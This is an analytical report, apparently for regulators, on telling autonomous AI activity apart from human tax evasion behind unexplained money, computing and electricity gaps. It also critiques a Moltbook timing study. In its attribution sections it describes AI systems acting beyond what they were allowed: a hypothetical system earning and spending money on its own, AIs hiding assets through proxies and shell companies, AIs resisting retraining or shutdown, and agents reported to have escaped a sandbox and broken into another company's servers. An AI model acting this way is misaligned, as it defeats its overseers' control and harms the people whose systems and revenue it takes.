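# Telling AI activity from human evasion behind unexplained economic discrepancies

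## Why would a regulator need to know whether an AI caused a discrepancy?

An unexplained discrepancy is a gap between the money, computing or electricity that someone measures and the amount that declared activity accounts for. The familiar causes are mistakes and people who hide income. AI systems that can carry out long tasks and pay for services are another possible cause, and a regulator who finds a gap may have to decide which of these produced it. Attribution means deciding what kind of actor caused the gap and, as a separate step, which particular actor it was. There appears to be no public record of a regulator tracing such a gap to an AI acting on its own.

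Halden Catalogues is an invented company with no staff and one director, who lives abroad and signs the accounts. It sells machine translations of shop catalogues and declares a steady €60,000 a month. Its cloud provider charges it €45,000 a month for computing, and an engineer at the tax authority estimates that the translations need about €5,000 of that. The accounts list the whole bill as "hosting". Nobody has told the authority what the other €40,000 of computing is used for.

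Current law generally treats AI as a tool or a product that cannot hold assets in its own right, according to *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), a paper on legal ties between people and AI systems. The proceeds therefore belong to Halden or to a person behind it. Ownership would be harder to determine if AI systems could own property.

### The proposal to let AI systems own property

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that AI systems about as capable as people should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them. Corporations already have roughly these rights. The purpose of the proposal is to keep humans safe, and the argument does not depend on AI systems being conscious or deserving anything.

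A company that owns an AI sharing 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it has reason to retrain the system or switch it off. A system with goals of its own has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma with schematic payoffs. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would have preferred peace.

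Small bargains can give an AI a reason not to attack, and an ordinary court can enforce them. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each exchange gives each side 3, and exchanges can continue indefinitely, but an attack ends them. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than an attack would have brought. The AI also needs property rights, because it would have no reason to bargain if it could not keep its payment. The right to sue keeps human offers from turning into threats. Threats of punishment do not help, because an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off has nothing more to lose. A grand peace treaty does not help either, because after a serious breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

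The argument has weak points, several of which Salib and Goldstein concede. It requires humans to have something to sell. They might, even to an AI that does every job better, if the AI is short of a resource people can live without, such as chips. If it is short of energy, the argument fails. Peace is also only one of two stable outcomes in the amended game, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack. Even AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which favours keeping the option of AI rights open, treats the effect of legal personhood on AI behaviour as unclear.

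### Why someone might add a cap, and what it would do

Effective property rights would make some AI systems rich. Salib and Goldstein accept this and describe how it could end badly. A dangerous AI that still gains from trade could spend its earnings on data, computing or weapons until it no longer needs to trade, and then attack. In response, they propose legal duties. The law could forbid an AI to improve its own capabilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons and political influence. It could also require AIs to log what they use computing for and to disclose information to regulators. Their shorter summary, *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), adds that rights give such rules their force, since an AI with wealth has something to forfeit.

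These duties restrict what an AI's wealth can buy, not how much it may own. A cap on AI wealth would be an additional rule, which someone might want if they doubted that a regulator could watch every purchase. Concern about AIs accumulating wealth is fairly common. AI Frontiers lists the risk that a powerful AI uses property, contracts or companies to gather wealth and political power at everyone else's expense. It mentions narrower bans, such as on AI bank accounts or stock trading, as a better-targeted response than refusing all legal status. soniafpearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay on whether AI agents should have to hold assets, fears that the systems that care most about money would end up holding most of it.

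However, a cap would partly conflict with the argument it amends. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI keeps the peace because future trade is worth more to it than the 5,000 it would gain from an attack. If a rule limited its total gain from trade to 4,000, attacking would again be its best move whatever humans did. These numbers are only illustrative, and a real cap would presumably limit what an AI holds at one time, so it could keep earning and spending. Still, the tighter the cap, the less an AI has to lose by breaking the law. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about taxes on foreign companies and non-citizens, where an extortionate rate would destroy the gains from granting them property rights.

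The cap would also create a reason to hide assets. An AI at its limit gains nothing from another euro in its own name, but it may gain a good deal from one it controls through someone else. It could pay a human proxy to hold assets or act in their own name on its behalf, use a shell company (a registered company with little or no business of its own), or divide its holdings among copies of itself. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should have inalienable ownership of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing they need to exist. It leaves open how the law should tell one digital agent from another, and a cap per agent means little until that is settled.

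The nearest existing analysis, by soniafpearson, considers the opposite kind of rule, a minimum amount of capital that agents would have to hold so that courts had something to seize. It describes much the same ways to evade the rule. An agent could pay a person to open an account or spread itself over several legal vehicles, and a costly rule pushes activity elsewhere. The argument is untested, since nobody has run such a regime. It applies fairly well to a cap, because a regulator enforcing a cap can also count only the assets it can see.

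No jurisdiction appears to cap AI wealth, and it is hard to see how one could while AI systems own nothing. In the United States, legislation is moving against AI personhood. AI Frontiers counts four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) that have banned it, and bills to do so in 12 states since 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually qualify for rights or personhood.

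Argentina comes closest to Halden's situation. President Javier Milei submitted a bill in May 2026 to create a corporate category for businesses operated by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The "automated company" could operate without employees, but it would still need a human administrator, as CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* explains. The company itself would own its assets and be liable for damage that its AI systems caused. Abel's *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (2026) still described the proposal as a bill on 2 October.

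A ban on AI ownership amounts to a cap of zero. An AI system that controls money today can only do so in someone else's name, so there is already some motive to conceal this.

### Three kinds of gap and five explanations

Hidden activity could show up in a business's finances, computing or electricity use. The examples here are again invented. A financial discrepancy is a gap in money, as when a company's bank account takes in €90,000 a month against declared sales of €60,000. A computing discrepancy is a gap between the processing power a business buys or uses and what its declared work needs, as at Halden. An electricity discrepancy is a gap between the electricity a site uses and what its declared equipment needs, as when a furniture warehouse draws 400 kilowatts day and night. One activity can cause several discrepancies. If Halden's spare computing earns money that goes into an undeclared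 account, there is also a financial discrepancy.

Five explanations compete for any such gap:

- Error or lawful unrecorded activity. Somebody at Halden forgot to switch off a set of test servers, or the company is developing a product that it does not sell yet.
- People acting by hand. The director sublets the machines to acquaintances and leaves the payments out of the books.
- People using conventional automation, which means software that follows rules people wrote. The machines run a trading bot, and its profits go to an account that the director has not declared.
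- Human-directed AI activity, in which an AI system works towards ends that a person set and supervises. The director has AI agents write and sell advertising copy under other brand names, checks the results and pockets the income.
- Autonomous AI activity, whose aims or essential steps an AI system chose without a person's instruction or approval. The system that Halden installed to handle translations has begun to take on other paid work and spends the proceeds on more computing.

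Before any investigation, ordinary error and evasion are presumably much more likely than autonomous AI activity. Autonomous activity can still involve people. Halden may be a shell company whose director is a human proxy, paid a monthly fee to sign documents. Investigators who find a shell company normally look for its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, regardless of who is named in the paperwork. If an AI controls the company, there may be no such person.

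### Automated, autonomous, and whose?

The question "was it an AI?" can combine three separate questions. The first is whether the activity was automated, meaning that a machine rather than a person carried out the steps. The second is whether it was autonomous, which depends on who chose the aims and the essential steps. The third is whose activity it was, which depends on who controls the proceeds and who has to answer for them. Evidence on one question may be worthless on another. Very regular payments suggest a machine, but not necessarily an autonomous one, since Halden's trading bot is a machine that has never chosen an aim.

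An incident from July 2026 shows how the three differ. OpenAI's agents, at work on a cybersecurity test, escaped their sandbox (a closed test environment) and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was automated, and it was also autonomous by the definition above, because people had set the test but the agents took an essential step, the break-in, without approval. Yet there was little doubt whose agents they were, since OpenAI had both built them and set them to work. As soniafpearson points out, OpenAI would have been the clear target of a lawsuit.

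The same distinction matters for a cap on AI wealth. An AI that acts without instructions may still be earning money for its owner, and that money is not AI wealth. Conversely, if AI systems could own property, a tax evader might hide money by putting it in the name of an AI that was still below its cap.

The table applies the questions to Halden, on the assumption that AI systems could own property up to a cap. The remedies are illustrative.

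| What happened | Automated? | Autonomous? | Whose? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten test servers | Yes | No | Halden's | Correct the accounts |
| Machines sublet by hand | No | No | The director's | Tax and a penalty for the director |
| Undeclared trading bot | Yes | No | The director's | Tax and a penalty for the director |
| AI agents that the director supervises | Yes | No | The director's | Tax and a penalty for the director |
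| AI takes its own work; Halden keeps the money | Yes | Yes | Halden's | Tax Halden and make it restrict the system |
| AI takes its own work; the director fronts for it | Yes | Yes | The AI's | Count the assets towards the cap, seize any excess, cut off the computing |

Between the sublet machines, the trading bot and the supervised agents, the remedy does not change at all. A tax authority that had found the director could stop there without ever learning which of the three it was dealing with. (Whether the law would require it to settle the AI question before acting is a separate matter.)

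A different remedy is needed when nobody directs the AI, because fining the director does not stop a system that the director does not control. AI Frontiers suggests that a judge might bar a lawbreaking AI from computing, which would at least restrict something the system needs. Fining Halden may not stop the AI either, since an AI with several companies could let one go bankrupt and continue operating through the others. soniafpearson calls this gap between what made the decision and what the law holds accountable the incidence problem.

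A regulator could do harm by mistaking either cause for the other. Salib and Goldstein want penalties for AIs to reflect how far a violation moved the AI towards being ungovernable, even if it had harmed no one yet, and they expect such penalties to look severe by human standards. A penalty that severe could ruin a small firm that forgot to switch off its servers. If the regulator mistook an autonomous system for a director evading tax, it would collect some tax and leave the system running.

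Some lawmakers would rather target people in every case. A bill introduced in the Missouri House of Representatives would let courts hold parent companies and controlling entities liable when an AI system causes significant harm and someone has deliberately left the AI-related shell company short of capital to avoid paying for it. That approach suits the versions of Halden in which the director is in control and keeps the money, but it would recover very little from a director who controls nothing and gets a small monthly fee.

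## How far do error and human evasion explain a discrepancy?

Error and human evasion probably explain most discrepancies, because there is so much of both. In the United States alone, unpaid tax runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. However, the official estimates are too rough to rule out some AI activity. A regulator looking at Halden's €40,000 of unexplained computing has to combine what it knows about ordinary causes with what it can observe about Halden. The calculation is short, but the result is often much lower than people expect.

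### How much tax goes unpaid, and why

The tax gap is the difference between the tax people and businesses owe and the tax they pay. In its annual estimate, *Tax gaps* (2026), the British tax authority HMRC put the UK gap at £59.2 billion for 2024–25, or 6.4 per cent of the £924.4 billion due. The IRS (2024), the US federal tax agency, projected that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for 2022, about 15 per cent of what they owed. It expected to collect $90 billion of that through late payments and enforcement, leaving $606 billion. The IRS has delayed newer figures that were due in autumn 2025, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

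Much of this money is missing for reasons other than dishonesty. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) attributes 35 per cent of the British gap to carelessness and 16 per cent to error, together about £30 billion. It attributes 12 per cent, or about £7 billion, to evasion. HMRC counts criminal attacks on the tax system and the hidden economy separately from evasion. For 2023–24, HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) attributes 9 per cent of the gap to criminal attacks, 5 per cent to the hidden economy, 12 per cent to disputes over what the law means and 12 per cent to non-payment.

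This breakdown is less certain than the total. HMRC calls it illustrative and bases it partly on assumptions and expert judgement. Small businesses account for 62 per cent of the gap, but TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* points out that little is known about which kinds of business and behaviour make up that share.

HMRC's breakdown of lost tax lists eight behaviours, and none of them is AI activity. If Halden's translation system had been earning money on the side, HMRC would presumably record the lost tax as carelessness or evasion by Halden, or as part of the hidden economy. A regulator can therefore infer very little from the absence of AI in the breakdown.

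The American tax gap is also a mixture, and Hemel, Holtzblatt and Rosenthal (2022), in *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray*, warn against treating it as a measure of evasion, which in American law means wilfully dodging a tax. The gap includes honest mistakes, tax that people admit they owe but cannot pay, and cases where the law is unclear. It also includes extra tax that an IRS examiner recommended and the agency later dropped. In ordinary audits from 2015 to 2019, only 63 per cent of the extra tax that examiners recommended remained after appeals and other reductions within the agency. But the IRS leaves out tax on income from crime, even though nearly two-thirds of convictions for federal tax crimes involve such income.

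*Tax Fraud* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimates the annual loss from fraud alone at between $116 billion and $304 billion, or roughly 2 to 6 per cent of tax owed. The estimate includes evasion in the shadow economy (business that people deliberately hide from the government), so it is not simply part of the IRS's tax gap. The range is wide, and the definition of fraud is also in dispute. Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds* reports that the head of the IRS objected to counting something as fraud when common kinds of noncompliance could explain it.

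Hidden income is far more common when nobody but the recipient reports it. Americans report their wages with 99 per cent accuracy, according to Johnson, because employers also report them and withhold the tax. For income with little or no outside reporting, such as some income from sole trading, farming and rent, the misreporting rate is about 55 per cent. If nobody outside Halden reports its sales, an investigator should be much less surprised to find undeclared income there than to find undeclared wages.

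### How the tax estimates are made

For VAT and excise duties, HMRC works mainly from the top down. It takes independent data on what consumers spend, calculates how much tax that spending should have produced, and subtracts the tax it received. For most direct taxes, such as income tax and corporation tax, it works from the bottom up. It audits taxpayers, in some cases a random sample of them, and scales the results up to the whole population.

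Auditors miss some undeclared tax, so HMRC multiplies the amount they find to estimate the total. HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) gives a multiplier of 1.908 for business owners who file their own returns, with a range of 1.000 to 3.075. If auditors found £100 of undeclared tax, the central estimate would be £191, with a range of £100 to £308. These multipliers came from American research of the late 1970s and early 1980s. HMRC had tried to derive its own by comparing auditors with one another, but it had too few cases per auditor. It planned to ask panels of experienced auditors instead.

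The IRS compares its auditors, whom it calls examiners, using a method called detection controlled estimation. The method assumes that less successful examiners missed what the most successful ones would have found on similar returns. In the simplest version, if one examiner typically finds $2,000 of undeclared income and the best finds $8,000, the IRS multiplies the weaker examiner's results by four. Hemel and colleagues report that for the years 2006 to 2013, the method added about two dollars for every dollar of noncompliance found in random audits of individuals, so about two-thirds of that part of the tax gap is money that no examiner found.

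According to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024), recent audits were not yet available for the largest components of the 2022 figure, so the agency applied compliance rates from older audits to the amounts that taxpayers reported for that year. Most of the rates for individuals came from tax years 2014 to 2016, those for small companies from 2009 to 2016, and those for large companies from 2005 to 2011. The agency publishes no standard errors. The older audits predate any AI system that could have run a business, so if AI systems had begun to hide income by 2022, the projection would largely have missed it.

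Revisions show roughly how far off a first estimate can be. HMRC put the British tax gap for 2022–23 at 4.8 per cent in 2024, 5.7 per cent in 2025 and 6.6 per cent in 2026. Its figure for 2023–24 rose from £46.8 billion to £52.8 billion in one year, an increase of £6 billion, which is nearly as much as the entire estimate for evasion. In the United States, the IRS (2023) first projected a gap of $688 billion for 2021. CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* reports that the IRS had raised this to $708 billion a year later.

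HMRC also rates the uncertainty of its estimates. In the 2026 edition, components that make up 35 per cent of the tax gap are rated "high" and another 14 per cent "very high"; none is rated lower than "medium". In Tax Adviser's *Tax gap up* (2026), Ellen Milner of the Chartered Institute of Taxation questions how far HMRC can rely on such figures when it decides what to do. They are certainly too imprecise to detect AI activity, since the total would look much the same if autonomous systems had cost the UK £1 billion in tax last year.

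### Output and payments that the statistics miss

Statisticians who measure GDP have a similar problem, because GDP is supposed to cover all production, including what nobody declares. They use the term "non-observed economy" for the part that ordinary surveys and records miss. It is much broader than tax evasion. The OECD's classification includes lawful work that people conceal from the authorities, illegal production, informal businesses, goods that households make for themselves, such as home-grown vegetables, and gaps in the data.

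Statisticians can estimate hidden output by comparing counts of workers. If a household survey finds more people working in construction than building firms declare, they multiply the difference by the output of a typical worker. People working off the books may produce more or less than that, which would make the estimate wrong. The method would also be poor at detecting AI activity, since an AI that takes on extra translation work adds output without adding a worker.

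Another way is to compare supply with use. If builders bought more cement than the declared construction could have used, some construction probably went undeclared. This method might work better for AI, because someone still has to sell the system its computing. But it works only if statisticians know how much computing a given output normally needs, and an error in that estimate would create its own discrepancy. Both methods correct a national total without identifying any particular business.

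The balance of payments records a country's dealings with the rest of the world. In principle, every transaction appears in it twice. An export, for example, appears once as a sale and once as the money or claim received in return, so the two sides should match. But statisticians collect the two sides from different sources, such as customs declarations, bank reports and company surveys, and the totals differ. They record the difference in an entry called "net errors and omissions". If a country's trade, income and transfers show a surplus of €10 billion, but the financial records show that its claims on foreigners grew by only €7 billion, the entry is minus €3 billion.

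That figure could come from late paperwork, wrong valuations or money that people moved abroad without declaring it. Because it is a net figure, errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a small entry does not mean that the records are complete. Hidden activity may also leave no trace in it. If Halden sold AI services to a foreign customer and put the payment in an undeclared foreign account, both the sale and the money would be missing from the records, and the two sides would still match.

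### Inferring hidden activity from electricity

Economists have also tried to infer hidden output from electricity use. People can leave a sale out of the books, but the power company may still have measured any electricity used in the work behind it. The method became well known in studies of the former communist countries in the 1990s, where official output fell much further than electricity use.

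The electricity method starts with a year for which someone has estimated the hidden economy by other means. Say official output was 100 and hidden output 20, for a total of 120. Some years later, electricity use has grown by 10 per cent. An economist using the method assumes that total output grew at the same rate, which gives 132. If official output is now 105, that leaves 27 for hidden output.

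The estimate of hidden output depends almost entirely on the assumption that output and electricity use grow together. If the economy now needs 5 per cent more electricity for each unit of output, perhaps because heavy industry has expanded, total output is about 126 and hidden output about 21. If it needs 10 per cent less because machines have become more efficient, the total is about 147 and hidden output about 42. A fairly modest change in electricity use per unit of output can therefore lower the estimate of hidden output by almost a quarter or raise it by more than half.

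Another objection is that much hidden work, such as childminding or street trading, uses little electricity, and some businesses use gas or diesel. Electricity use also varies with weather and prices. The starting estimate of hidden output has to come from some other method, so any error in it carries into later estimates. The most serious problem for this report is that computing, including AI workloads, can use a great deal of electricity without producing a matching amount of output.

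The method may be more useful for a single site, where an engineer can list the equipment and measure how much power each machine draws. An investigator can tell that the furniture warehouse drawing 400 kilowatts day and night is being used for something other than storing furniture, without assuming anything about the national economy. But meter readings cannot distinguish a person mining cryptocurrency from an AI system doing paid work.

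Electricity theft is hard to measure because stolen power appears as a loss to the network, not on the thief's meter. If a network takes in 1,000 megawatt-hours and bills customers for 900, engineers might calculate that 60 of the missing 100 were lost as heat in the wires. Utilities call the other 40 non-technical losses, which include broken meters and billing mistakes as well as theft. Theft alone requires a separate estimate, usually from inspections, and inspectors tend to go where they already suspect a problem.

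Some of this theft powers cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by solving puzzles. In *Crypto-Hotwire*, Coutinho, Pires and colleagues (2021) studied unauthorised mining that used machines and electricity at their own university in Rio de Janeiro. Security systems produced 144 notifications of mining in the first two months of 2018. That count overstates the activity, since only about three machines were found mining and the same equipment repeatedly triggered notifications, roughly seven on most days. It also doesn't show how common such mining is elsewhere.

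The case resembles what a regulator might expect from a hidden AI. Computers used power without the owner's authorisation to make someone a profit, and the mining produced no more network traffic than ordinary desktops do. But people had installed the software and collected the coins. In one episode, a user had left mining passwords in a file, which let investigators work out when each session started and ended. Ordinary digital evidence tied the mining to a person's account, which electricity readings could not have done.

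### What a signature adds

None of these estimates says how likely it is that an AI caused the discrepancy at Halden. That depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of discrepancies that have a given cause before anyone examines the details. It also depends on signatures, meaning observable features that are more common under one explanation than under another. The likelihood ratio measures how much a signature helps: it is the number of times more probable the signature is under one explanation than under its rival. A rule of probability known as Bayes' theorem combines them:

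posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are what a regulator should believe after seeing the signature.

Suppose a regulator has 10,000 discrepancies, of which autonomous AI activity caused 100. The prior odds of AI activity are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. Suppose also that a signature appears in 83 per cent of the AI cases and 17 per cent of the others. The 83 per cent is an illustrative figure, taken from the accuracy a study achieved in separating bots from people on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The likelihood ratio is 83 divided by 17, or about 4.9.

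The signature marks 83 of the 100 AI cases and 1,683 (17 per cent) of the other 9,900. So 83 of the 1,766 marked cases, or 4.7 per cent, are AI cases. The formula gives the same answer, since odds of 1 to 99 multiplied by 4.9 are about 0.049 to 1, a probability of 4.7 per cent.

A marked case is more than 95 per cent likely to be something other than an AI, though people may take "83 per cent accurate" to mean that it is 83 per cent likely to be one. The signature is therefore a poor basis for telling Halden that an AI has taken over its accounts. It is still useful for deciding where to look, because it cuts the pile from 10,000 files to 1,766 and keeps most of the AI cases, leaving only 17 among the 8,234 unmarked files.

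### When several signatures agree

More signatures can help a great deal if they are independent, meaning that once the cause is known, the presence of one does not make another more or less likely. Their likelihood ratios then multiply. Three independent signatures of the same quality have a combined ratio of about 116, and a case that shows all three has a 54 per cent chance of being an AI case. About 57 of the 100 AI cases would show all three, along with about 49 of the 9,900 others. A regulator who insists on all three would therefore miss about 43 of the AI cases.

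If the three signatures repeat the same information, the probability stays at 4.7 per cent. For example, if one scheduling program triggered Halden's payments, invoices and server log-ins at exact hourly intervals, the timing of the second and third would add nothing to the evidence from the first. The same problem arises with the mining notifications in Rio, where 144 alarms came from about three machines and so provide far fewer than 144 independent observations.

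Real signatures will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. To find out where, a regulator would need to count how often the signatures appear together in cases whose cause it already knows, but it has no collection of such cases for autonomous AI activity.

### Telling an AI from an ordinary bot

The worked example hides a problem by grouping every other explanation as "the rest". Conventional automation, human-directed AI and autonomous AI all run on software, so a signature that is good at distinguishing software from people may be useless for telling the three apart.

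Suppose the other 9,900 cases consist of 1,900 in which people use conventional bots and 8,000 that involve error or manual work. The signature is very regular timing. It marks 83 per cent of the bots, exactly as it does the AIs, but only about 1.3 per cent of the manual cases. The totals are the same as before:

| Cause | Cases | Marked by the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI activity | 100 | 83 |
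| People using conventional bots | 1,900 | 1,577 |
| Error or manual work | 8,000 | 106 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,766 |

The likelihood ratio for AI activity over manual work is more than 60, which is strong evidence, but the ratio for AI activity over bots is exactly 1. Before the signature was observed, AIs accounted for 100 of the 2,000 cases that ran on software, or 5 per cent. Afterwards they account for 83 of 1,660, which is still 5 per cent. The regulator can conclude that a machine was probably at work, but has learned nothing about who chose its aims.

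Adding more signatures of this kind does not help. Even if the errors of three such signatures were independent within each row of the table, together they would remove nearly all the manual cases but leave the ratio of AIs to bots unchanged. The probability of an AI could never rise above 5 per cent, however many such signatures the regulator collected. The earlier figure of 54 per cent is right only if the signatures also separate AIs from bots, so each new signature needs a likelihood ratio against the most plausible rival explanation, not just against the average case.

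The ratio against a bot would rarely be exactly 1. A simple bot might be more regular than an AI that stops to deal with unexpected problems. Very regular timing would then be evidence against an AI.

### When nobody knows the base rate

The base rate of 1 per cent is invented. Nobody knows the real rate, which may be close to zero today and would presumably rise if AI systems could own property and had limits to evade. The next table changes only the base rate.

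| AI cases per 10,000 discrepancies | Probability of an AI after one signature | After three independent signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 93% |
| 100 | 4.7% | 54% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 1.2% |

The same three signatures can make an AI cause nearly certain or leave it very unlikely, depending on the base rate in each row. One signature makes an AI cause more likely than not only if AIs already cause more than 17 per cent of discrepancies. A regulator that is unsure whether the base rate is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000 should give a range of probabilities, which for one signature would be 0.5 to 35 per cent.

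The tax figures do not show how often error or evasion explains a discrepancy. HMRC attributes 12 per cent of the tax gap to evasion, but this is a share of the money, not of the cases, and a few large evaders could account for much of it. The tax gap also includes losses that no auditor found, whereas a regulator needs to know what causes the kind of discrepancy it has found.

The base rate also depends on which companies Halden is compared with. Halden has no staff and buys far more computing than its declared work needs. AI activity may be more common among companies like that than among all businesses with a gap in their accounts, so a higher base rate could be reasonable. But a regulator that raises the base rate because of Halden's heavy computing use cannot then count that use again as a signature of AI activity.

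To estimate the share of discrepancies caused by autonomous AI, a regulator could pick discrepancies at random and investigate each until it knew the cause. If it found no autonomous AI in 300 cases, it could be fairly confident that the true share was below about 1 per cent, because if the share were 1 per cent, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 300. The sample has to be random, since ordinary audits target taxpayers who already look suspicious.

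Investigators would also have to recognise an AI when a case involved one. If they recognised only half of these cases, the same 300 cases would rule out only shares above about 2 per cent. Tax authorities can estimate how much their auditors miss by comparing them with better auditors or asking experienced ones. No auditor has found a case of autonomous AI, so the size of any correction for missed cases would be a guess.

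## What do timing and transaction regularity show?

Regular timing can be strong evidence that software is running. It is much weaker evidence that an AI is acting autonomously, because conventional bots also follow schedules and people decide when most software runs. Most of the research concerns either Ethereum or Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On Ethereum, researchers used timing to distinguish software from people. On Moltbook, where every account was supposed to be an AI agent, they used it to distinguish agents that posted unprompted from those that someone had told to post. A regulator looking at Halden would instead need to determine whether an autonomous AI or a conventional bot produced the record.

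### How to measure regularity

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the intervals between actions divided by their mean. Suppose payments from one of Halden's accounts are 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 hours apart, and payments from another are 0.5, 1, 2 and 12.5 hours apart. The mean interval is four hours for both, but the standard deviation is about 0.14 hours for the first and 4.9 hours for the second, so the coefficients are about 0.04 and 1.2.

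A perfectly even schedule scores 0. Actions at completely random moments score about 1 over a long record, and a score well above 1 usually means bursts of activity with long pauses between them. Because the measure divides by the mean gap between actions, an hourly schedule and a weekly one can have the same score.

The coefficient can miss a schedule that is obvious from the clock times. If Halden's accounting program sends invoices at 9:00, 13:00 and 17:00 every day, the intervals are 4, 4 and 16 hours. The coefficient is about 0.7, which looks fairly irregular even though the program always runs on time.

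### Prompted and unprompted agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a site where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. But owners could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw let outsiders post as any agent. When agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity, it was unclear how much of this came from people. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out from the timing of posts.

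Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an AI agent running on its owner's machine and wakes it at set intervals. Each time it wakes, the agent reads the site, decides whether to post, and goes dormant again. Li describes a cycle of at least four hours. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who tells it to post immediately makes those intervals less even.

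The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Li calculated a coefficient only for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, and left out comments because an agent can reply as soon as someone mentions it.

| Coefficient of variation | Accounts | Share | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
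| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

Li classed 15.3 per cent of these accounts as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced. "Autonomous" here means only that nobody seems to have prompted the individual posts. The owner may still have set the agent's aims and supervised the results, which a regulator would call human-directed AI activity.

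Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so how often the cut-offs give the wrong answer is unknown. Simple arithmetic suggests they could do so fairly often. An agent that wakes exactly every four hours and posts on a random half of those occasions would have a coefficient of about 0.7, which puts it in the unclear group. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups.

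Short records can cause the opposite mistake, making irregular activity look regular. An account that made five posts at completely random moments would have between a one in eight and a one in five chance of scoring below 0.5, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. When Li extended the study from ten days to fourteen, the autonomous share fell by 4.7 percentage points because some accounts that had looked regular turned out not to be.

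The study attracted attention mainly for its conclusion that none of the six viral Moltbook stories Li traced, including the claims of consciousness and the mock religion, had started with a clearly autonomous account. However, Li could use timing to classify the first poster in only four cases, with three in the irregular group and one in the unclear group. Four accounts picked at random from all those classified would include no autonomous ones about 51 per cent of the time. The result is therefore compatible with people having started the stories, but it adds little evidence that they did.

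### The shutdown as a test

A security breach forced Moltbook offline on 31 January. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the paper's start and end times are about 68 hours apart. When the site returned on 3 February, it had reset every agent's login credentials, so owners had to log their agents in again.

Li treated this as a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that affects some accounts differently from others. If irregular accounts really had people behind them, they should have come back sooner. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. (The paper's main classification gives 54.8 per cent overall. The gap is still large with that figure, but smaller.)

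The test has a serious weakness, because every owner had to log in again, including those whose agents then ran without any prompting. An early return is therefore evidence of an attentive owner. Attentive owners may prompt their agents more often, which would explain the result, but they can also leave an agent to its schedule. The same problem would arise if a bank froze Halden's account until the director identified himself. If payments resumed within the hour, investigators would know that the director answers his messages, but not who chooses the payments.

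The shutdown may also have created some of the irregularity it was supposed to test. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for three days before the shutdown and for seven days after it. It would have 58 intervals of four hours and one very long one. A 44-hour gap would raise its coefficient to about 1.1, and a 68-hour gap to about 1.6. Either way, a perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced. Li describes removing intervals shorter than one second but does not mention removing the shutdown gap. If the gap stayed in the data, accounts that had posted before the breach and then returned would look irregular for that reason alone, while accounts that first appeared afterwards would not.

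The paper also gives conflicting accounts of who came back first. It reports that 47.9 per cent of active accounts looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February, up from 9.2 per cent just before the shutdown, and attributes the rise to scheduled agents resuming before their owners returned. It gives the opposite explanation for the first six hours. Both figures could be right, since they cover different periods, but the two explanations are hard to reconcile.

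Li looked for support in other features of the accounts, including promotional language, phrases suggesting that an agent had completed an assigned task, and signs that the owner's account on X was disposable. Neither the content features nor the ownership features were significantly associated with timing. Both scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

Li interprets this as a sign that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of human involvement. That may be right, but it leaves timing without corroboration. Two good signatures of the same cause should tend to appear together. Suppose half the accounts are prompted, and two signatures each appear in 83 per cent of the prompted accounts and 17 per cent of the rest. Even if the signatures are independent within each group, about 36 per cent of all accounts would show both, compared with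 25 per cent if the signatures were unrelated. An association close to zero suggests that at least one of the features is a poor sign of prompting. The poor sign could easily be the content features, which relied on simple matching of words and phrases. Li accepts that the content features cannot validate the timing measure.

### Who sets the schedule?

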